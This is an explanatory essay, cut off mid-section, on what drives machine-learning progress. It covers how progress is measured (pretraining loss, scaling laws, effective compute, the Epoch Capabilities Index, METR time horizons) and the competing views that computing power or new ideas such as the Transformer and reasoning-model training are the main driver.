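# What Drives Progress in Machine Learning: Compute, Ideas, Data, Institutions and Feedback

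## What progress in machine learning means and how it is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data. Engineers do not write out the rules for recognising a cat or finishing a sentence. They write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the program does well on examples. Since about 2012 most of the field's well-known results have come from neural networks, models that pass data through many layers of simple arithmetic. Progress over that time has been continuous but uneven, and histories of the field tend to dwell on a few bursts:

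- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network that ran on graphics chips, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2017: researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model since.
- 2020: GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, handled new tasks after a few examples in its prompt.
- 2024: OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.
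- 2025: late in the year the models of Anthropic, a rival company, began to improve about twice as fast on a broad index of capability, by the reading of the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*.
- 2026: from February OpenAI's models got better at predicting text about seven times faster than before, as Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated.

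Explaining what drives the field means explaining both these bursts and the steady improvement between them. That first requires a way to measure progress, and the measures in use give conflicting results, sometimes even about whether a burst happened.

### Training, loss and the scaling law

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss on a test text is the average of −ln p over all its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token adds 2.3 to the sum if p was one tenth, 0.69 if p was one half, and almost nothing if p was close to one. The loss is also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes training a language model as training a compressor, because a token the model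 expects takes few bits to store, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

During training, the software calculates whether increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the loss on a batch of text. It adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes.

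Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model does the prediction exercise just described on an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models learn in post-training.

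Researchers who pretrained many models of different sizes found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, which they call a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets the size of the avoidable part of the loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, a and α by fitting the curve to a series of training runs. The fit assumes that the developer splits the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data.

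Because the exponents are small, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. If α = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the avoidable loss takes about a million times the compute. A developer whose compute grows by a constant factor each year should therefore expect the loss to fall by less each year. A loss curve that suddenly steepens, as OpenAI's did in 2026, needs further explanation.

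### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The formula holds for a fixed recipe, meaning one network design, one training method and one kind of data. A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. An essay in *Gradient Updates*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, calls all such improvements "software progress", whether they come from algorithms or from data. Its examples are the replacement of the LSTM, an older network type, by the Transformer, and the arrival of reasoning models.

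The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. Suppose a laboratory finds a recipe that needs a quarter of the compute of the old one, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the laboratory also uses ten times as much compute as before, its effective compute is 4 × 10 = 40 times the old figure, so the old recipe would need 40 times the original compute to match the new model. With the illustrative exponent above, the avoidable loss falls by about 17%, compared with 11% from the extra compute alone.

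Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so in this example compute accounts for 62% of the gain in log terms and the recipe for 38%. Much of the quantitative literature does this calculation for real models. The calculation assumes that the recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large runs, which is false for scale-dependent improvements. The factor also depends on the measure of performance. For example, a post-training method that leaves the pretrained model unchanged has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1 if the measure is pretraining loss, but possibly a very large one if the measure is a mathematics exam.

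### Loss as a yardstick

Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase that had been kept out of training. Cotra and Denain, who work at the evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to the series, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

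Loss is a useful measure because it gives a precise number for both weak and strong models, and it has no ceiling like that of an exam, which becomes useless once every model gets full marks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up while many benchmarks (standard test sets with scores) have gone out of date. But a drop of 0.01 in loss doesn't correspond to any particular ability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

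Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. Mowshowitz points out that the figure depends on a model's tokenizer and the data used, and that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, because recent models train more heavily on code and the test text is code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material. After he corrected for tokenizers, the three sets of figures correlated strongly. This weakens Ord's suggestion but doesn't rule it out, because Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models. Ivanov also notes that loss can, in principle, be a poor guide to ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable.

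Post-training is the largest part of progress that pretraining loss leaves out. As Kaplan stresses, pretraining loss does not depend on post-training at all. Measuring how much is left out requires a metric that covers the finished product.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks test finished models, but each one covers a narrow range of difficulty. Early models all score near zero, later ones all score near the maximum, and a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. They suppose that every model m has a single capability k and every benchmark b a difficulty d and a slope s, and that

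score of m on b = σ(s·(k − d))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark of slope 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above scores 88%. A computer then searches for the values of k, d and s that best reproduce the actual scores, of which Ho and colleagues had 1,324, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable numbers, because chains of other models and tests link them.

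Only the relative positions of the scores are meaningful, because the predictions would stay the same if we added a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretched the whole scale and flattened the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, the reasoning model o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year. The published index reports the same measure on a scale with larger numbers, and Ivanov gives its trend as 16.6 points a year.

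Recent estimates measure how much capability progress pretraining loss misses. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the published ECI scale, as they appear to be, the 22-point difference amounts to well over a year of progress at the usual rate. Ivanov tested the relationship more systematically, using base-model loss and release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the best open-weight models overall.

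The index has its own weaknesses. Because it gives each model a single number, the ranking of two laboratories can depend on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. They also think their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well. Finally, the spacing of the scale depends on the choice of the logistic curve. A slightly different S-curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in almost the same order, but change the distances between them, which are the basis for claims about the speed of progress.

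### The time horizon

METR's time horizon was an attempt at a unit that people could understand without statistics. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on software and research tasks that ranged from a second or so to many hours. They then had AI models try the same tasks, about eight runs per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and for each model fitted a logistic curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of human time. One can write the curve as

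P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a human and β sets how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter: if β were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works. A horizon of twelve hours does not mean that the model can replace a person for that long.

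Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) had reported horizons of about a working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, based on a METR update that used much longer tasks.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate of a model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Estimates also become less precise as models approach the limits of the test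 tasks. When METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the figure literally because the test suite had few very long tasks and the model had nearly exhausted it. METR's own staff acknowledge the problem in the second half of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which says that measurement is becoming more difficult.

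The other limitation is coverage, since the original tasks were all software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had to use rougher data to extend the method to areas such as self-driving. Tasks with checkable answers also make models look more capable than they are. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

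### Why "twice as fast" depends on the yardstick

None of these three scales has steps that are physically equal, as a thermometer's degrees are, so any statement about the speed of progress depends on an unstated choice of axis. For the time horizon of 2025 models, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* compares a doubling time of seven months, which means growth of about 3.3 times a year, with one of three and a half months, which means about 10 times a year. Progress became twice as fast if measured in doublings, but three times as fast if measured by the yearly growth factor. If measured in hours, progress speeds up even when the doubling time stays constant. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, two and a half months later, had one of about twelve, so one minor release added more hours than the entire previous history of the field.

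Equal multiples of human time, such as the doublings most people prefer to count, are not equal steps in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty for AI varies with human time on 228 tasks and found that it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

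These measures of progress are related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), with each additional unit of capability corresponding to a horizon about forty times longer. A straight line on their scale therefore corresponds to an exponential on METR's, and disagreement over whether AI progress is "really" linear or exponential is mostly about which scale to use. Loss can also be converted to effective compute. If a single scaling law holds throughout, the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute equals the yearly fall in loss divided by α(L − E), where L is the loss, E is its floor and α is the scaling exponent. The divisor shrinks as the loss approaches its floor, so if loss starts falling seven times faster, the logarithm of effective compute must be growing more than seven times faster.

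The choice of axis cannot explain every disagreement. Stretching a scale smoothly can bend a straight line or straighten a gentle curve, but it cannot remove a sharp corner. OpenAI's loss has a corner in February 2026, while the ECI and METR's capability index have none at that date, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The reverse happened earlier. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that includes the 2024 trend break in the ECI. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which would let loss and test scores diverge, though they offer this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Another possibility is that pretraining sped up in 2026 just as the easy gains from reinforcement learning were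 running out. Anyone who says that progress accelerated in a given year therefore has to say which stage of training they mean.

Effective compute can be used to divide the credit for a gain between compute and the recipe, but not to determine what caused either to improve. In the example of the fortyfold gain, compute got 62% of the credit and the recipe 38%. Those shares would be the same if the laboratory had found its recipe by running thousands of trials on the new machine, although without the machine it would have lost both factors. They would also be the same if investors had paid for the machine only because an earlier recipe had worked so well. Accounts of progress in machine learning disagree about which input, if it had been missing, would have slowed progress the most. The candidates are computing power, new concepts, data and engineering, the institutions and tools that researchers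 happened to have, and the help that earlier progress gave to later progress.

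## The view that computing power drives progress

Computing power has grown more than any other input to machine learning, and people who call it the main driver of progress argue that the other inputs have largely followed it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in 1976. Researchers now quote the version by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin.

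### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were constant. If it were, almost the only way to improve a program would be to build in more human knowledge of the problem. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten years, and a method that can use the extra power overtakes one that can't.

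Sutton gives four examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode strong players' understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, with special hardware. Go followed the same pattern some 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. In vision, researchers began with hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes. Modern networks have little built-in structure beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image.

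In Sutton's account of each case, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from a rival approach that used search or learning. He thinks built-in knowledge can even hold a field back, because it complicates programs in ways that make extra computing power harder to use. He argues that a method lasts only if it keeps improving as computing power becomes very large, and he names only search and learning as methods that seem to do so without limit. He concludes that researchers should build in procedures for discovering how the world works, not their own discoveries.

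Sutton chose his four cases to illustrate the lesson and did not count how often each approach won. The winning programs also used ideas such as convolution and self-play, and he grants that cheap computing mattered once someone had found "a means" to use it well. His history is good evidence about which ideas last, but weaker evidence that computing power alone sets the pace of progress.

### From a hypothesis to an investment plan

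GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, and many people had expected such an increase to bring diminishing returns. *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), written in the month GPT-3 was announced, extended Sutton's lesson about the past into a forecast that the benefits of size would continue. According to the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that works at any scale, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge if they simply train larger versions on more data. The reasoning is that a small network can reduce its loss with shallow tricks, such as learning which words are common, but when those run out, the easiest way left to predict text better is to learn the skills that went into writing it.

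A hypothesis like this doesn't tell an investor how much to spend, but scaling laws do. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the best-known set for language models in 2020. A developer could now use small training runs to estimate the loss of one a hundred times larger before paying for it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected the 2020 advice on how to divide the compute, which was an efficiency gain in itself. Their law has the form

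L(P, D) = E + G/P^γ + B/D^β

where P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the unavoidable loss, and G, B, γ and β are constants fitted to experiments. Training compute C is roughly proportional to P × D. Because γ and β turn out to be about equal, the loss is lowest when P and D grow together, each in proportion to √C. A hundred times the compute should therefore go into a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. Putting √C in place of P and D gives back the simple law, loss against compute, with exponent α = β/2.

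The law thus gave developers a model size, a quantity of text and an expected loss for any budget. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* infers from it that compute is likely to run short before data, because the need for data grows only half as fast as compute in log terms. Developers still had to take some of the plan on faith, because the law predicts only loss, not abilities.

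### How fast computing power has grown

Developers have followed the plan. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The table adds growth rates from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, *Data Insights* and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
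|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models of all kinds | since 2010 | 4.4× |
| Training compute, leading language models | since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training | current trend | 3.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total capacity of AI chips | year to mid-2026 | 2.6× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49× |
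| OpenAI's computing power | 2024 and 2025 | about 4× |

The total capacity passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that has become the usual unit for such counts. OpenAI alone went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

These figures fit Sutton's conclusion better than his explanation. He credited the falling price of computing, but most of the recent growth comes from larger budgets. If training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, cheaper computing contributes a factor of only about 1.4, and spending accounts for 78% of the growth in log terms. Chips might have become cheaper whatever AI researchers did, but investors spend more on training partly because earlier models worked, so the growth of compute is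 partly a result of progress as well as a cause. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms make computing power more valuable, so companies buy more of it.

### Why progress would come in bursts

On this view, progress is uneven because computing power grows in large steps. Epoch AI found that chips' performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most new spending. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest data centre rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 the following February and 300,000 in June 2025. Budgets can also jump, as they did in 2023 after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Because developers release finished models, the public may see a year of steady purchases as one leap.

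The view that computing power drives progress explains GPT-3 well. It also explains much of AlexNet's success, since graphics chips made it practical to train a large network, though others cite AlexNet as an example of a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines. More recent bursts of progress are harder to explain this way. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. By then, growth in chip sales had slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold. The faster rise coincided with a new training method, not with a jump in the supply of chips. Computing power may still have contributed, since large-scale reinforcement learning needs a lot of it and chips bought in 2023 may have taken a year or more to yield better models.

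The burst of 2026 poses a similar problem. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute budget for the year is about triple that of 2025, in line with its earlier growth. With a fixed recipe, that should produce a slowly flattening loss curve rather than one that falls seven times faster. OpenAI could have moved more compute into final training runs, since most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Such a shift could produce one large drop in loss, but it would be unlikely to keep the curve steep for most of a year.

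### Why ideas would follow compute

The compute view must also explain better algorithms, which have plainly contributed a lot. Epoch AI's essay on the compute-based framework lists three possible sources: theoretical insights that work immediately, insights that help only on large machines and so aren't adopted until those machines exist, and insights found by trying many candidates, which itself takes computing power. If most better algorithms come from the second or third source, hardware also determines how fast algorithms improve. The essay recommends accepting this only tentatively.

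Some evidence supports this view. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the Transformer with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, while improvements of this type helped small models little or even harmed them. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier to two such scale-dependent improvements. A researcher limited to small machines would have had little reason to adopt either.

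Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found evidence against this view. He estimated the compute used to develop each of a set of innovations, then checked which ones a strict limit would have ruled out. Half would have been possible for a team that never used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, or never had more than eight H100 chips. Finding ideas, then, often takes little compute. But Barnett's figure counts innovations without weighting them by value, and a team that can develop an idea on eight chips may still need thousands to learn that it matters.

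If experiments are the bottleneck, progress should be proportional to the growth of compute. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative experiment compute yields r doublings of software efficiency, and that experiment and training compute both grow by g doublings a year. Software efficiency then grows by r·g doublings a year and effective compute by (1 + r)·g. With r = 1, for illustration, effective compute grows 25-fold a year if compute grows 5-fold, but only 6.25-fold if compute grows 2.5-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model of this type to predict METR's time horizon under forecasts of slower compute growth. The paper presents its central assumption as contestable, since that assumption rules out AI systems speeding up software research without more hardware.

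### Researchers as a second input

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tested the compute view on about five decades of data. They estimated the stock of computing power in the United States from official investment figures and the price of computing, allowing for depreciation. This stock doubled about every two years, while AI patents and publications doubled only about every ten, so research output did not rise in proportion to compute.

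To explain the gap, they added the number of researchers as a second input, in a formula that economists use for ordinary production:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in computer-science occupations, and A is a measure of productivity. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk took α from national accounts rather than fitting it to their series. Research organisations pay employees about 80% of the value they add, which implies α = 0.2 under standard assumptions about competitive markets. Five doublings of K in ten years then multiply output by 2^(5 × 0.2) = 2, which matches the one doubling they observed.

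That match is a little too close, because it leaves none of the observed growth to be explained by an increase in the number of researchers. The full formula, with both inputs, still fits well over time (R² = 0.88 for papers and 0.93 for patents), but any two series that grow steadily for decades will correlate strongly. Performance on machine-learning benchmarks grew much faster than papers did, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI took a growing share of all computing, which their estimate of K does not capture. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

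Their result shows that "main driver" can mean two things. With α = 0.2, doubling the computing power raises output by 15% and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%, so an extra researcher-year can be very valuable. But Douglas and Verstyuk call the growth of computing power the dominant factor, because computing power doubled many more times than the number of researchers did. The value of α may be out of date for the largest laboratories. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a payroll share of 80% is unlikely to describe the company.

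### Why hardware and algorithms have improved at similar rates

Huge companies make chips, while many small groups invent algorithms, mostly for their own special problems. One would expect two such different activities to advance at different speeds. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that they have not. Hanson (2013), in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, collected these comparisons:

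| Problem | Years | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 | 1,000× | 43,000× |
| Sparse linear equations | 25 | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Motion of many interacting bodies | 30 | 10^7× | 10^10× |

On a log scale, algorithms supplied about 60% of the gain in all three. Their estimated share is about half for chess and Go programs. *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* attributes 40% of the gain in computer vision from 2012 to 2022 to better algorithms and 60% to more compute and data.

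Hanson prefers the explanation that hardware drives both. Programmers may have plenty of decent ideas but lack the machines to explore them. They may also know of better algorithms that aren't yet worth using. For example, suppose one method takes n² steps on a problem of size n and another takes 1,000 × n. The second is slower for any problem smaller than 1,000, but a thousand times faster at a size of one million. As machines grow and people attempt larger problems, they switch to the second method, and the switch looks like algorithmic progress even though the method is old.

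Hanson considered other causes and found them less convincing. Many digital technologies have not improved quickly, so being digital is not enough to explain the pace. The usual histories give little weight to better software tools as a cause of progress in both fields. He had also not heard that new algorithms make each generation of chips possible. If the common cause lay outside computing, for instance in how fast researchers learn and share results, other technologies should have kept pace.

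There may also be less of a coincidence to explain than the table suggests. Hanson claims only that the rates are within a factor of two of each other, and some of his other cases, in physics simulation, came from a list selected because software had improved them. His explanation can be tested, though. Chips had largely stopped getting faster at doing steps one after another, while their capacity to do many steps at once was still growing. If hardware is the cause, algorithms that work step by step should have improved more slowly as well, while algorithms that run in parallel should have kept improving as before.

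## The view that new concepts drive progress

Sutton, whose essay is the best-known statement of the compute view, is now looking for a new idea. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. His search for a new idea is compatible with his essay, since someone still has to find the methods that make good use of computing power.

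People who call new concepts the main driver of progress argue that a good idea makes a period of rapid progress possible, developers use the idea up by scaling it, and the gains then shrink until someone finds another. In their view, spending mostly determines how fast developers exhaust each idea.

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper, was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025. He thought a second age of research was starting, "just with big computers".

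Sutskever argued that companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared models trained with current methods to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever didn't think more practice problems would make models like the second student.

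Sutskever also argued that finding a new idea takes little computing power. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. Barnett's estimates of the computing power needed to develop innovations also suggest this. But Patel objected that the Transformer became dominant only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

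The Decoder (2025) reports Sutskever's later clarification that scaling would continue to produce improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. In July 2026 SSI announced a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up" (NVIDIA, 2026). His theory predicts this order, in which the idea comes before the added computing power. SSI guards the research closely, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the idea is good.

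### What others think is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, wants the largest change of direction. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which Smith (2025) describes as an attempt to build "world models". A world model predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system can use it to plan by comparing many sequences of actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. LeCun wants systems to learn these models from video and other sensory data. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says they also need lasting memory, planning and reasoning.

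LeCun has not softened his view of language models in 2026. In April, Brown University (2026) reported that he saw them as essentially a dead end and that AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reported that, at a summit in the summer, he acknowledged that language models can write code and pass the bar exam but called them "completely useless" for signals such as industrial video.

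François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objects to how the field measures success. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By this definition, high skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He designed a test called ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Years of scaling barely raised language models' scores on ARC. When OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024, Chollet called it a real breakthrough. He added that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same result, and that further progress depended on new ideas.

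Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, takes a position between the two camps. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "one or two more big breakthroughs" were probably necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all human cognitive abilities. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. But he also thought known techniques still had plenty of room to improve, and he rejected LeCun's view that large models are a dead end. He was sure they would be a key component of AGI, but didn't know whether they would be the only one.

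Hassabis then put AGI five to ten years away. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that his forecast shortened over the year, to three to five years in June and two to three in October. The change could mean that he expects the missing breakthroughs sooner, or that he now thinks fewer are missing. In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which fits the compute view.

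### What was new in the Transformer

How much a new concept contributes depends on what one counts as new. Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the summary after the network reads that token, and f is a function the network learns. The summary has a fixed size, so details from early in a long text tend to get lost. The steps also have to run one after another, which wastes most of the capacity of a chip that can do thousands of operations at once.

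Attention gives the network direct access to every earlier token. For each token i the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then builds a new representation of the token:

z_i = Σ_j w_ij·v_j, where w_ij is proportional to exp(q_i·k_j / √d)

The sum runs over token i and those before it, d is the length of each key, and the weights w_ij add up to 1. A token gets a larger weight if its key matches the query. In "Anna thanked Tom because he had helped", the query for "he" can match the key for "Tom", no matter how many words separate them.

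Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had already added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, made the new claim that the recurrence could be removed. The formula for z_i doesn't depend on the z of any other token, so during training a layer can process all positions at once. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent layer takes 1,000 steps in sequence, while an attention layer makes about 500,000 comparisons that can run in parallel. The Transformer does more arithmetic in fewer sequential steps, which was worthwhile only because parallel chips had become cheap.

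### What was new in reasoning models

Before o1, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to make language models' answers more pleasing to human raters. For reasoning models, the reward depends on something that can be checked without human opinion, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Sutskever told Patel that the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before producing a solution. The checker grades only the solution, and the training procedure applies that grade to every step.

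The Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of this method with its R1 model in January 2025. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the procedure compares each attempt's score with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, every step in the right attempts gets a weight of +0.75, which makes such steps more likely, and every step in the wrong ones gets −0.25. Nobody shows the model how to reason, but habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often.

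The mathematics goes back to 1992. The new idea was to treat a language model's own written working as the sequence of actions to reinforce, and to do so on a large scale. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so this kind of reinforcement learning had to wait for pretrained models that sometimes got hard problems right. Scaling produced those models, which researchers in 1992 could not have had.

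### Kuhn's paradigms and the return of neural networks

Sutskever's account of alternating ages resembles the theory of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on normal science, solving puzzles within a shared paradigm, which is a set of exemplary achievements and standards. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it. A rival paradigm then replaces it and changes which problems matter and what counts as a solution.

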